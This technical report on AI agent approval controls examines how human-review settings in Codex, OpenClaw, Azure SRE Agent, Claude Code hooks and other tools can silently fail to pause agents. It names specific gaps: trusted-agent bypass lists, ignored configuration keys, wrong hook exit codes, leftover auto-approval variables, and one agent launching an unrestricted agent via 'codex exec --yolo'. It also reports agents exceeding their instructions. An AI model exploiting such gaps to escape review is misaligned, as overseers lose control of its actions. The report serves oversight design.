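OpenAI describes the last three rows, and the first follows from the defaults. In the second row, the proxy "does nothing", in OpenAI's words, but this is harmless because the other setting already blocks everything the proxy could have filtered. Only the third row leaves access unrestricted. A developer could reach it by turning on the network and assuming that a list of permitted domains, written earlier under `network_proxy`, applies by itself. The list doesn't apply until the developer also enables the proxy.

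The fourth row is safe only if the policy is narrow. When the proxy is on and the domain list is empty, Codex blocks all external destinations, the opposite of how LangChain treats an empty map. But if the list contains the wildcard `*`, Codex permits every public destination that no other entry denies.

Network settings also affect which commands need approval. In `workspace-write` with `on-request`, the example produced 10 prompts, 6 of them for network use. Turning on `network_access` without the proxy moves the 6 network commands inside the boundary, so only the 4 writes outside the project folder still cause prompts, even though the approval policy hasn't changed. Turning on the proxy restores part of the boundary, because OpenAI lists network requests that the policy blocks among those that can go to a reviewer.

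### OpenClaw's "security" and "ask"

OpenClaw is agent software that can run shell commands on a user's own machines. One machine, the gateway, coordinates the system, and the others are nodes. The November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes two settings for these commands. `security` determines which commands may run. `deny` blocks all of them, `allowlist` permits only those on a list, and `full` doesn't require a match on the list. `ask` determines when OpenClaw prompts, and can be `off`, `always`, or `on-miss`, which prompts only when a command isn't on the list.

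| `security` | `ask: off` | `ask: on-miss` | `ask: always` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deny` | All commands blocked | All commands blocked | All commands blocked |
| `allowlist` | Listed commands run, others blocked | Listed commands run, others prompt | Every command prompts |
| `full` | Every command runs | Unclear | Every command prompts |

The defaults for gateways and nodes are `full` and `off`, so a new installation runs every command without prompting. If commands run in OpenClaw's sandbox instead, `security` defaults to `deny`.

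The same page has a sample policy whose `defaults` block sets `security` to `deny` and `ask` to `on-miss`. These are the sample's fallback values for agents without their own entries, but someone skimming the page could mistake them for the values OpenClaw starts with. Neither pair produces a prompt, because the sample's `deny` blocks everything before `on-miss` can take effect, and a new installation allows everything.

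An operator who starts from the real defaults and wants some review might change only `ask`, from `off` to `on-miss`. The documentation supports two readings of the resulting combination, `full` with `on-miss`. On the literal reading, any command that isn't on the list is a miss and should trigger a prompt. But `full` doesn't require a match, so OpenClaw might not check the list. In that case, no command could miss and the setting would do nothing.

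There is some evidence that `full` with `on-miss` isn't equivalent to `full` with `off`. OpenClaw is moving users to a single `mode` setting, and says that of the two, only `full` with `off` has an exact equivalent in it. The difference could be that `on-miss` prompts, but there are other possible explanations. For example, when OpenClaw runs Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent, `on-miss` makes OpenClaw check Claude Code's shell commands against the list. In some sessions with `full` and `off`, OpenClaw skips its approval checks altogether, and `on-miss` can prevent that. Without the source code or a test, it remains uncertain whether `full` with `on-miss` prompts. An operator who wants a prompt for every unlisted command can avoid the question by pairing `on-miss` with `allowlist`, as OpenClaw's ready-made `cautious` policy does.

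### The host's own policy

OpenClaw keeps approval settings both in its configuration, which contains the policy the operator requests for the agent, and in a separate approvals document on each machine that runs commands. Where the two differ, the stricter one normally applies. If the configuration is set to `full` and `off` but the machine's document has `ask: always`, OpenClaw still prompts. To remove prompts, an operator has to relax both.

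This rule protects against the kind of cancellation that occurs in Codex, because a permissive setting in one place can't override a strict setting in the other. It doesn't help if both are permissive, as they are by default. It also doesn't apply when an operator gives a session on the gateway full permissions, which override a stricter approvals document on that machine. If the session's effective settings are `full` and `off`, OpenClaw skips the approval checks. Tightening `ask` for that session restores the checks, but not the priority of the machine's stricter document.

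The exception can also cancel a third setting, `strictInlineEval`, which is off by default and requires approval for commands that contain program code, such as a short script passed to `python -c`. The setting applies even under ordinary `full` and `off`, so an operator might rely on it as the last check on an otherwise unrestricted agent. But a full-permission session that skips the approval checks skips this one too. OpenClaw also skips it for "elevated" commands, which authorised operators can run under a temporary override, but only if both the configuration and the machine's document allow `full` and `off`.

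The model can use the `ask` parameter in a tool call to make the policy stricter for that command, but not looser. But if the request comes from a chat channel and the machine's effective `ask` setting is `off`, OpenClaw ignores the parameter. A command could therefore run without a prompt even when the agent correctly judged it to be risky and requested one.

### When nobody can answer OpenClaw's prompt

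A further setting, `askFallback`, determines what happens if a prompt is necessary but OpenClaw can't reach anyone, or the prompt times out. The default is `deny`, which blocks the command. With `allowlist`, the command runs only if it is on the list. With `full`, the fallback adds no restriction of its own, so the result depends on `security`:

| `security` and `ask` | `askFallback: deny` | `askFallback: allowlist` | `askFallback: full` |
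|---|---|---|---|
| `allowlist`, `always` | Blocked | Listed commands run | Listed commands run |
| `full`, `always` | Blocked | Listed commands run | Every ordinary command runs |

The bottom right cell works like HiveMQ's "Continue" option, except that commands `strictInlineEval` has caught still need explicit approval.

A fallback that has no effect when an operator sets it can also become important later. OpenClaw's `yolo` preset, for people who want no prompts, sets `security` to `full`, `ask` to `off` and `askFallback` to `full`. With `ask` off there are no ordinary prompts, so the fallback rarely matters. OpenClaw's commands let an operator set each field separately, so an operator who later decides to review everything might change only `ask` to `always`, in both places. The change looks successful because prompts appear whenever someone is available, but overnight the old fallback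 lets unanswered commands run. Changing `askFallback` back to `deny` prevents this.

### Review by a model

A gate can also trigger correctly but send its request to software instead of a person. In Codex, the `approvals_reviewer` setting determines who answers, and its default is `user`. If a developer changes it to `auto_review`, a second Codex agent reviews most requests that would otherwise go to a person. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), that version, released in August, added a command-line flag, `--approve-for-me`, that does the same without editing the configuration file.

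The main agent works inside its sandbox as before. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, it submits a request, and the reviewing agent receives the proposed action with a condensed record of the conversation and relevant tool results. The record omits the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI reports that it rarely does. The reviewer then approves or denies the action and gives a reason.

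OpenAI's argument for a separate reviewer is that the main agent's job is to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a particular action should run. It looks for attempts to send private data to untrusted places, search for passwords, weaken security or cause irreversible damage. Its policy denies critical-risk actions and usually permits low-risk and medium-risk ones. A high-risk action can run only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it.

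Auto-review fails closed, so an action doesn't run if its review breaks down or times out. After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to seek the same result by another route, and to find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

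In the earlier example, `workspace-write` with `on-request` would still produce 10 requests, but the reviewing agent would answer them, and a person might see none before the commands ran. A denial would still stop the command, and the Codex app displays each automatic review with its outcome. But an organisation that had promised its customers human approval would not be providing it. The exception is Computer Use, which lets Codex operate other applications on the computer. Its requests for access to an application still go to the user.

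Auto-review depends on the same boundary as human review. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and notes that with `never` there is nothing to review. By the same reasoning, with `on-request` and `danger-full-access` the reviewer would receive only the few kinds of request that don't depend on the sandbox. A developer could turn on `auto_review`, expect a second agent to check every risky command, and get almost no reviews. OpenAI's own configuration, described in *Running Codex safely*, turns on `auto_review` but avoids this problem by permitting only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes.

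## Overrides, limited scope and rules lost before enforcement

An operator can write a correct approval policy that does not reach the running agent. A more specific setting may override it, or the agent may have copied the policy's rules before the operator changed them. The software that reads or translates the policy may drop a rule. Sometimes the agent requests approval, but a leftover test setting triggers an automatic response before any person sees the request.

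### Azure SRE Agent's fallback mode

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It investigates incidents in a customer's Azure cloud systems and can fix them, for example by restarting a service. Microsoft's *Run Modes* (October 2026 version) describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did.

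The settings page shows an agent-wide mode, which defaults to Review. An operator who checks only that page would conclude that the agent asks before it changes anything. But the agent-wide mode is a fallback for work that has no mode of its own. Incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle incoming alerts, have their own mode, and so do scheduled tasks. Both default to Autonomous. For an incident that matches a plan,

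mode = the plan's mode if it has one, otherwise the agent-wide mode

The form for creating a plan starts with Autonomous selected, so a plan made with it already has a mode and the fallback never applies. Another version of the same guide, on Microsoft Learn, says operators don't set run modes at the agent level. The two versions disagree about the fallback but give the same defaults for plans and tasks.

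Suppose a production web service slows down and Azure Monitor, Microsoft's monitoring service, raises a severity 1 alert. The agent-wide mode is Review, and the operator has created a plan for such alerts without changing the form's default. The incident then proceeds as follows:

1. The alert matches the plan's filters, so the agent investigates in the plan's mode, Autonomous.
2. The agent finds high memory use and decides to restart the service.
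3. The software looks for custom checks and for rules about individual tools. The operator has written none.
4. A restart is an Azure infrastructure operation, which would wait for approval in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the software approves it automatically.
5. The service restarts, and the operator receives a message that begins "Done:".

In Review mode, the operator would have seen the proposed restart with buttons to approve or deny it, and a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. In Autonomous mode, the operator learns about the restart only after it happens.

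In Microsoft's tutorial on creating a plan, the form labels the default option "Autonomous (Default)", and an icon beside it opens a summary of what autonomous execution means and what the operator is responsible for. The finished plan appears in a list with a column for its autonomy level. However, the tutorial's last step tells the operator to check the plan's status, agent and severity in that list, but not its autonomy level. A newer walkthrough, Microsoft's *Step 4*, from November 2026, tells the operator to select Review because Autonomous is the default, and then to confirm that the list shows the plan in Review mode.

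Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. It also advises operators to start with Review, watch what the agent proposes for two to four weeks, and switch a plan to Autonomous only if they always approve its proposals. An operator who accepts the form's default skips that trial period.

A plan can also exist without the operator having written it. Microsoft's *Incident platforms* describes a "quickstart" plan that an operator can enable when connecting an alert source. It handles Azure Monitor alerts of severity 0 to 2, or PagerDuty's P1 incidents, in Autonomous mode. The Microsoft Learn version of the guide describes the plan as optional in one place, but warns in another that the software creates it automatically on first connection. It also warns that a quickstart plan runs alongside the operator's own plans and can cause the agent to process an incident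 twice. If the operator had set a severity 1 plan to Review, one investigation could propose a restart and wait for approval while the other restarted the service. Microsoft advises operators to look for the quickstart plan and delete it.

Older marketing could reinforce the wrong impression. In an undated community post, Microsoft claims that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval". That may have been accurate when published, and it still fits the agent-wide default, but it doesn't fit a new response plan.

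### What Review mode leaves out

Setting the plan to Review makes the agent wait for approval before the restart, but Review mode adds approval buttons only to Azure infrastructure operations. These include commands to the Azure command line and to Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers. The agent still sends emails, posts to Microsoft Teams and queries outside data sources without approval. An operator who sees it wait before a restart might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to wait before emailing customers about the outage.

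For those actions Microsoft points operators to two other controls. Hooks are custom checks that run before a tool call, and only administrators can create them. Tool access policies are lists of tools to allow, ask about or deny. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains how they combine with run modes. The software consults hooks first, then policies, then any approval requirement built into the tool or its connector, and finally the run mode. For the restart, this gives:

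| Rule that covers the restart | Plan in Review mode | Plan in Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits for approval | Runs |
| Policy "ask" | Waits for approval | Runs |
| Policies "ask" and "allow" | Runs | Runs |
| Policy "deny" | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hook "ask" | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| Hook "allow", policy "deny" | Runs | Runs |

An "ask" policy therefore has no effect on a plan in Autonomous mode, because the software approves the request itself. An operator might learn that Review mode doesn't cover email, write an "ask" rule for the email tool as Microsoft suggests, and leave the plan in the default Autonomous mode. The agent would still send every email without waiting for approval. To make an autonomous plan pause, the operator needs a hook that returns "ask".

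The third row matters because any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and that rule takes priority over a matching "ask" rule. "Ask" and "deny" rules exist only at the global level, where only administrators can write rules. Microsoft presents the conversation-level "allow" rule as a way for an on-call engineer to skip approval for a tool they have already checked. A conversation-level rule can't override a global "deny", but a hook can, and the software records every such override in an audit log. Microsoft doesn't describe a similar record for when Autonomous mode cancels an "ask" rule, and the cancelled rule stays in the settings.

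### Permit's trusted-agent bypass

Permit.io, which sells access-control software, offers a gateway between agents and the servers that provide their tools. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, from a preview build of its documentation, lists three ways to require approval. An administrator can require it for one tool, for every tool on a server, or for tools at or above a chosen trust level. A call needs approval if any of these settings requires it.

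A fourth setting works in the other direction. The "Trusted Agent Bypass" list contains the identifiers of agents that skip the approval check, and it takes priority over all the other policies. Let T, V and L be true when the tool's own switch, the server's policy and the trust level require approval for a call, and let B be true when the agent is on the list. Then

P(*a*) = (T OR V OR L) AND NOT B

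For an agent on the list, B is true and P(*a*) is false for every call. If an administrator sets the server to require approval for all tools, the setting has no effect on that agent. It still works for every other agent, so the administrator continues to see requests, as with other partial gates.

Permit.io intends the list for automated jobs, such as test pipelines and scheduled tasks, that no one is available to approve. That is a sensible use, but the exemption applies to the agent rather than the job, so if someone later gives a listed agent a tool that deletes repositories, the exemption covers that tool too. The gateway's ordinary permission check is a separate step, so it presumably still limits which tools the agent may call.

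The list is in the same section of the server's page as the approval policy, so an administrator who checks that section can spot a listed agent. The approval history is less helpful. It shows requests that someone approved or rejected, that timed out, or that the software cancelled. A bypassed call creates no request, so it should leave no entry.

Permit.io's gateway is cautious in other respects. It rejects any request that nobody answers within five minutes, and administrators can't change that to automatic approval. They can extend the deadline while they review a request.

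### Letta's approval defaults

An approval rule can also be set too late to cover existing agents. On Letta, a platform where developers create agents and attach tools to them, each tool has a `default_requires_approval` field. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools* explains that the platform applies the field's value when a developer attaches the tool to an agent. If the developer later changes the field to require approval, the change affects only future attachments, and agents that already have the tool keep using it without approval.

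Suppose five agents have a tool named `database_write`, which needs no approval. A developer sets `default_requires_approval` to true, then creates a sixth agent with the same tool. Only the sixth agent pauses before writing to the database. If the developer tests the change on that agent, the test succeeds even though the other five are unaffected.

Letta warns about this directly above its instructions for changing an existing tool. But the sample code under the warning contains the comment "All agents using this tool will require approval". This is true of the new agent created in the next lines, but a developer who copies the code without reading the warning would probably think it also applies to existing agents.

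The tool's record shows the default, but the developer can list an agent's tools to see the `requires_approval` value that applies to each. Letta also provides a command to change that value for one agent and one tool, so the developer would have to run it five times, once for each older agent. Letta doesn't describe any message showing how many existing agents a change to the default has missed.

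The same rule has a protective side. If a developer relaxes the default, agents that already required approval should continue to require it.

Azure SRE Agent has a similar gap. When someone without administrator rights creates a scheduled task through the API, the software won't let them choose a mode with more autonomy than the agent-wide one. It checks this only at creation, and each run uses the mode saved with the task, so making the agent-wide mode stricter later would not affect existing tasks.

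Letta's approval setting covers only tools that run on Letta's servers. Letta describes tools that run in the developer's own program as "implicitly approval gated", because the program has to execute them itself. The developer can add a human review step before execution, but if the program executes every request as it arrives, no person reviews them.

### Configuration keys the parser ignores

Many programs read their approval rules from a text file of named settings, or keys. The parser, the code that reads the file, looks for the keys it was written to handle. Some parsers report an error if the file contains any other key, and others skip that key.

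OpenHuman, an agent program for desktop computers, silently ignores any `always_ask` key in a user's configuration file. In a pull request (a proposed code change), a contributor explains that the autonomy settings lack `deny_unknown_fields`. This option in serde, the library that Rust programs commonly use to read such files, turns an unknown key into an error. The contributor adds that the key "already had no effect", so the change would take nothing away from anyone who had it.

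That is correct from the developers' point of view, because the program behaves as before. But it also means that a user's `always_ask` list had never caused a pause. The user sees a file that lists the tools to ask about, and the program starts normally.

A user could easily believe the key is real. In the source code for ZeroClaw 0.6.9, ZeroClaw Labs describes an approval manager that checks two lists, `auto_approve` and `always_ask`. Someone who learned the key from ZeroClaw and tried it in OpenHuman would lose the rule without seeing an error.

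Misspelt values are often safer than misspelt keys. ZeroClaw refuses to load `read_only` in place of `readonly`, as described earlier, because its parser recognises the key and finds a value it can't accept. If a parser ignores unknown keys, it never examines the value of a misspelt one. The program then uses its default for the setting the user meant to change, which may be to ask or to allow.

### Rules a translation layer drops

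TanStack AI, an open-source library for building AI applications, lets a developer write one policy for several coding agents. TanStack's *Policy*, in a version from October 2026, describes a function, `defineSandboxPolicy()`, that takes lists of commands to allow, ask about or deny, and a default for everything else. An adapter translates the policy into the permission settings of the harness (the program that runs the agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or xAI's Grok Build).

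In TanStack's policy, if several rules match, "deny" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow", whereas in Azure SRE Agent "allow" overrides "ask". TanStack also requires approval for unlisted commands if the developer sets no default. But some harnesses can't express certain rules, in which case the adapter skips those rules with a warning and the run continues.

TanStack describes a case in which a developer sets the default to "allow" and writes a single "deny" rule for `rm -rf *`, which covers commands that delete whole folders. Claude Code enforces the rule, but Grok Build and Codex keep approving commands automatically and don't enforce the "deny" list. The agent could delete a folder that the policy is meant to protect, and only the outer sandbox would limit the damage. TanStack recommends Claude Code to developers who need a "deny" rule for particular commands.

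The loss seems to happen in TanStack's translation of the policy, not in Codex. Codex has command rules that can forbid a command by its opening words, but TanStack uses Codex's approval and sandbox settings instead. A developer who knows that Codex can block commands might therefore expect the policy to work.

The policy looks the same in the code whichever harness runs. TanStack says that skipping a rule produces a warning, but not where the warning appears or whether the "deny"-only case produces one. A developer running agents on a server might miss a warning in a log, because nothing fails. TanStack also says near the top of its guide that every run using the sandbox "now follows the policy", but lists the exceptions much later, under "Advanced".

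A translator can also make a rule stricter when there is no exact equivalent. One of TanStack's sandboxes filters network traffic with a tool that can allow or deny a destination but can't ask a person for approval. When a policy is set to "ask" for the network, TanStack gives the tool the same list of permitted destinations as for "deny". The agent may fail to reach a site that a person would have approved, but it doesn't gain access that the policy withheld.

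### Exit codes in Claude Code's hooks

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a developer can write a hook, a script that runs at a chosen moment. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before each matching tool call and can block it. The script reports its result with an exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes. By Unix convention, 0 means success and any other number, usually 1, means failure.

According to a November 2026 version of Anthropic's hook reference, a Claude Code hook blocks a tool call only if it returns exit code 2. If it returns 1 or any other nonzero code, Claude Code records an error and continues. Anthropic had the same rule in July 2025. A policy check that follows the usual Unix convention, using `exit 1` for forbidden commands, therefore detects those commands but doesn't stop them.

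| Result of a `PreToolUse` hook script | Does the hook block the call? | Sign of a problem | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 0, no output | No | None | No change |
| Exit 2 | Yes | The agent receives the script's message as an error | No change |
| Exit 1, no output or plain text | No | "hook error" notice | Blocks the call |
| Script missing | No | "hook error" notice, "No such file or directory" | Blocks the call |
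| Script exceeds its time limit, by default 10 minutes | No | None described | Blocks the call |

Calls that the hook doesn't block still go through Claude Code's normal permission system, which may ask the user for approval, so a failed hook doesn't necessarily remove all review. The failure matters most when the developer has relaxed the normal permissions, relying on the hook to catch dangerous calls.

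The last column describes a setting Anthropic added in version 2.1.295. With `onFailure` set to `"block"`, a hook that crashes, times out or can't start blocks the call. Anthropic suggests testing it by leaving the script missing and asking for a harmless command such as `ls`. The setting also changes how Claude Code treats JSON, a structured text format that a hook can print to explain its decision. Normally, if a hook exits with 1 but prints valid JSON, the JSON alone decides the outcome. With `"block"`, the exit code counts as a failure even if the JSON allows the call. JSON can't override exit code 2 on `PreToolUse`.

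Exit code 2 doesn't block every event. On `PermissionRequest`, Claude Code ignores exit code 2 and continues unchanged, so the hook has to deny the request in JSON. On `PostToolUse`, exit code 2 can't stop the tool because it has already run.

A hook can also fail without showing a notice. One of Anthropic's sample scripts blocks commands that begin with `rm`. It uses a separate program, jq, to extract the command from its input, then compares the result with `rm`. It exits with 2 if they match and 0 otherwise. If jq isn't installed, the extracted text is empty and doesn't match, so the script exits with 0. Claude Code treats that as a success, so `onFailure` doesn't help, and the error about the missing program goes only to the debug log. Anthropic tells readers to install jq before trying the samples, but a script that works on one developer's computer may later run on a machine without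 it.

A longer script can lose a denial in a similar way, because its exit code is normally that of its last command. If a script runs a policy check and then uploads usage figures, a successful upload returns 0 even though the check returned 2. Anthropic's sample avoids this by exiting with the check's code whenever that code isn't 0.

The hook may not run at all if its matcher, the pattern that selects tools, is wrong. To cover every tool from a server named "memory", the developer has to write `mcp__memory__.*`. Claude Code compares the shorter `mcp__memory` as an exact name, so it matches no tool. As with a misspelt name in LangChain's map, this raises no error. The `/hooks` menu would still list the hook, because it shows what the developer has configured.

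On Windows, installing other software can change a hook from failing closed to failing open. If Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a Unix-style shell that comes with Git for Windows, a failed `PreToolUse` script can block the call even without `onFailure`. Once someone installs Git for Windows, the same failure lets the call proceed, even though the developer hasn't changed the hook. Setting `onFailure` explicitly prevents this. But Anthropic advises against relying on a hook's `if` condition, an optional filter on a tool's arguments, for strict rules, and recommends the permission system instead.

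### Automatic approval left over from testing

Developers need to test agents without a person clicking "approve" hundreds of times, so several products include a setting that approves actions automatically. If that setting reaches the live system, the policy still works and the agent still pauses, but software gives the approval instead of a person.

GL AIP, an agent platform from GDP Labs, has an approval override controlled by an environment variable, a named value that a program reads from the system it runs on. GDP Labs' *Human in the Loop Approvals* explains that when `GLAIP_HITL_AUTO_APPROVE` is `true`, the software approves every request before it shows a prompt or runs the developer's own approval code, so neither can stop a call. GDP Labs describes the variable as a tool for local testing and automated test runs.

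In the quick-start sample, the first line of settings uses an environment variable to turn on automatic approval, and a few lines later the agent's configuration sets `hitl_enabled: True`. Both settings are correct for a test. But environment variables are often set outside the program's code, for example in a server's startup file, so someone reviewing the agent's code before release could see that review is enabled and miss the variable that makes approval automatic. For remote runs, a developer can guard against this by passing `auto_approve=False` in the code, which overrides the variable.

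The run's data stream could also mislead. It shows each approval request as pending and then as approved, rejected or skipped after a timeout, and GDP Labs lists no separate value for automatic approval. For the office agent from the first section, with its 12 emails and 3 deletions, the stream would show 15 requests and 15 approvals. A human reviewer who approved everything would leave the same record, though automatic approvals would probably arrive unusually fast.

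Apart from this variable, the remote approval component defaults to rejecting requests. It does so when nobody has supplied a prompt, approval code or automatic approval, and when the approval code crashes or returns an invalid answer.

Drako, a product that enforces rules on agents, provides a stand-in reviewer for tests called `MockHITLResolver`. The developer lists the tools it should approve or reject and sets a default for the rest. Drako's sample rejects `delete_file`, approves `send_email` and sets the default to "approve". If this stand-in stayed in the released code, the office agent would send its 12 emails without a person's approval, and the stand-in would reject its 3 deletions.

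The outcome would be worse for other tools. Drako's sample configuration requires approval for `delete_database` and `send_wire_transfer`, but the sample stand-in mentions neither, so its default would approve both. The configuration file would still require a human decision on each, while the stand-in that overrides it would be in a different file. Anyone who reads the code could recognize the stand-in by its name, so this mistake is easier to find than a stray environment variable.

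Drako also claims that its approval system satisfies Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. If every request went to a stand-in, the configuration would be the same but no human would be involved. Drako records every approval, rejection and timeout in an audit trail, but doesn't say whether the trail distinguishes a stand-in's decisions from a person's.

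### When no reviewer is available

Developers also have to decide what their software does when an action needs approval and nobody can give it. ZeroClaw's first approval workflow, in the code change *feat(approval): interactive approval workflow for supervised mode (#215)*, showed a prompt only to people using the command line and automatically approved requests that came through any other channel. An operator who tested the `always_ask` list at the command line would have seen it work, but the same agent would have run the same tools without asking when someone messaged it through a chat service. By version 0.6.9, ZeroClaw Labs had reversed this, and the software denied requests from those channels. Later versions send approval requests through the chat channel itself, as the first section described.

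Spring AI Playground, a tool for building and testing agents, rejects unanswered approval requests. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* describes a dialog in which the user can approve or decline a tool call. If the user closes the dialog or doesn't answer within two minutes, the software declines the call and tells the model that the user declined, so that the model finds another way or reports that it couldn't finish instead of trying again.

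The same applies to outside programs that use the Playground's tools. When one of them calls a tool that needs approval, the Playground asks the program to show the user a confirmation card, and denies the call if the program can't. ZeroClaw's first workflow also had a channel with no way to ask, but it approved instead of denying.

If the office agent ran overnight in the Playground with approval required for emails and deletions, it would not send or delete anything. Under HiveMQ's default timeout, all 15 actions would go ahead, and in OpenClaw the outcome would depend on `askFallback`. Declining by default leaves legitimate work for someone to deal with in the morning. But the operator finds out because 12 people haven't received their emails, whereas nobody has a reason to look at the settings when the software approves by default and the work gets done.

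Spring AI Playground also makes it harder to lose human review by accident. Approval is on by default for every tool above the lowest risk level. When a user turns it off for a tool, the Playground shows a "Reduce human oversight?" dialog before making the change. Turning approval on for a tool from an outside server lowers its displayed risk rating by one level, on the assumption that a person now checks each call. That assumption holds for the Playground's own dialog, but the Playground relies on an outside program to put the question to a person, and the lower rating would be unjustified if that program accepted confirmations automatically.

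## Why these traps are built and go unnoticed

Software that refuses to act without approval leaves work undone when nobody is available, as the Spring AI Playground example showed. Vendors who let agents run without asking usually make the broader argument that constant prompts interrupt long tasks and make reviewers careless. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it only supports asking less often. It doesn't explain why software gives no warning when a setting that should make it ask has no effect. Older research on server software is more helpful here because it shows that developers often don't regard an ignored setting as a fault.

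### The case for fewer prompts

OpenAI argues that approval prompts can make users less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside the company. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. If each request took ten seconds to read and answer, all 720 would take two hours, and the agent would be idle each time until someone responded. The proportion varies with the task and the sandbox's configuration.

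According to Trębacz and colleagues, some frustrated users switch to Full Access, while others keep the prompts but approve commands they don't fully understand. Others write rules that let Codex run broad classes of command outside the sandbox. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with no approvals and no sandbox, so the first agent could have handed any restricted task to an unrestricted one.

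OpenClaw's argument is mainly about speed and choice. *Safer Than YOLO* describes making every command that isn't on the allowlist wait for a person as "good for strict setups, noisy for busy agents". Running without prompts ("YOLO") is faster, and OpenClaw considers it suitable for trusted automation or machines that already have an outside sandbox. For everyday use, it calls running without prompts "too blunt as the only good answer", and it has added an optional mode in which a model reviews unlisted commands and sends uncertain ones to a person. But it has left the default for gateways and nodes at `full` with `ask` off, on the principle that protection shouldn't take away the operator's choice. A new user who changes nothing therefore gets the behaviour that OpenClaw considers too blunt.

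Anthropic started from the opposite default, with Claude Code asking before every file write and shell command. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the company concedes that a user therefore can't start a large task and walk away. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds approval fatigue as a second drawback of frequent prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on several paid plans would stop asking about each action. Instead, a classifier model would sort actions into safe and risky. The payroll company Gusto had adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

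All three companies describe a real trade-off and were promoting automatic review as the answer to it. None of their arguments requires an ineffective review setting to look effective. A product can allow every action by default and still display "no action will wait for approval" beside the switch.

### How often Claude Code users approve

The most detailed public figures on approval come from Anthropic. Some are from its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which The Greek Courier reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and The Decoder reports on in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The rest are from the two posts on how auto mode works and why it became the default.

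| Measure | Result | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved, earlier post | 93% | Not stated |
| Permission prompts approved, August 2026 | 97% | Sample and period not stated |
| Proposed plans rejected | 39% | Sample and period not stated |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, new users | About 20% | Interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
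| Users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | Settings files of active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Reported with the June 2026 settings data |

In the February study, the rate of full automatic approval rose gradually as users gained experience. The Greek Courier repeats Anthropic's interpretation that users steadily come to trust the agent. Anthropic also gives a simpler explanation: Claude Code required manual approval by default, so users who wanted the agent to act more independently had to change the setting, and some of the rise may just reflect the time they took to do so.

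The 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a reviewer who read every one would still approve most of them. When Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, on real requests to leave the sandbox, it approved 99.1 per cent. The rejection rate for plans shows that Claude Code users are willing to refuse things, but a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command because it sets out a whole approach in advance.

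A controlled experiment gives better evidence because it includes commands that a careful reviewer should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

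Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Those two rates suggest how a policy's length affects its usefulness. The office agent from the first section makes 200 tool calls a day, of which 15 send or delete something. If it asked about all 200, three-quarters of the requests would arrive after the reviewer had answered 50, whereas asking only about the 15 would keep the reviewer well below that number. The true rates for office work could be quite different from those for coding, but the experiment supports a short list of consequential actions over a rule that covers everything, and it doesn't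 support leaving the list empty.

An inert gate probably does real harm, even if people catch only one dangerous command in seven. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a manager shown an email to a customer may well look harder. An operator who believes that review is on also has less reason to add a sandbox, narrower permissions or automatic review than one who knows that no one is reviewing the agent.

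From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session at different rates.

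Its figures for classifier errors also depend on the test. The classifier missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands in the experiment and, Anthropic reports, 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company describes auto mode as an improvement for people who had turned off prompts, and as "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

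### Rules that users write to stop the prompts

In the settings-file data, users weakened their own gates. About 5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules allowing interpreters, programs such as Python and Node that run whatever code they receive. Anthropic regards allowing an interpreter as practically equivalent to allowing any shell command. The share of users with at least one allow rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

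A user with a rule that allows all Python commands may still be in the mode that asks for approval, and still see prompts for other commands. But the agent can do anything through Python without approval. The user wrote or accepted the rule, but probably to stop repeated prompts about a test script, without considering that it also covers a script that deletes files. An administrator who checks only the permission mode would also miss the gap.

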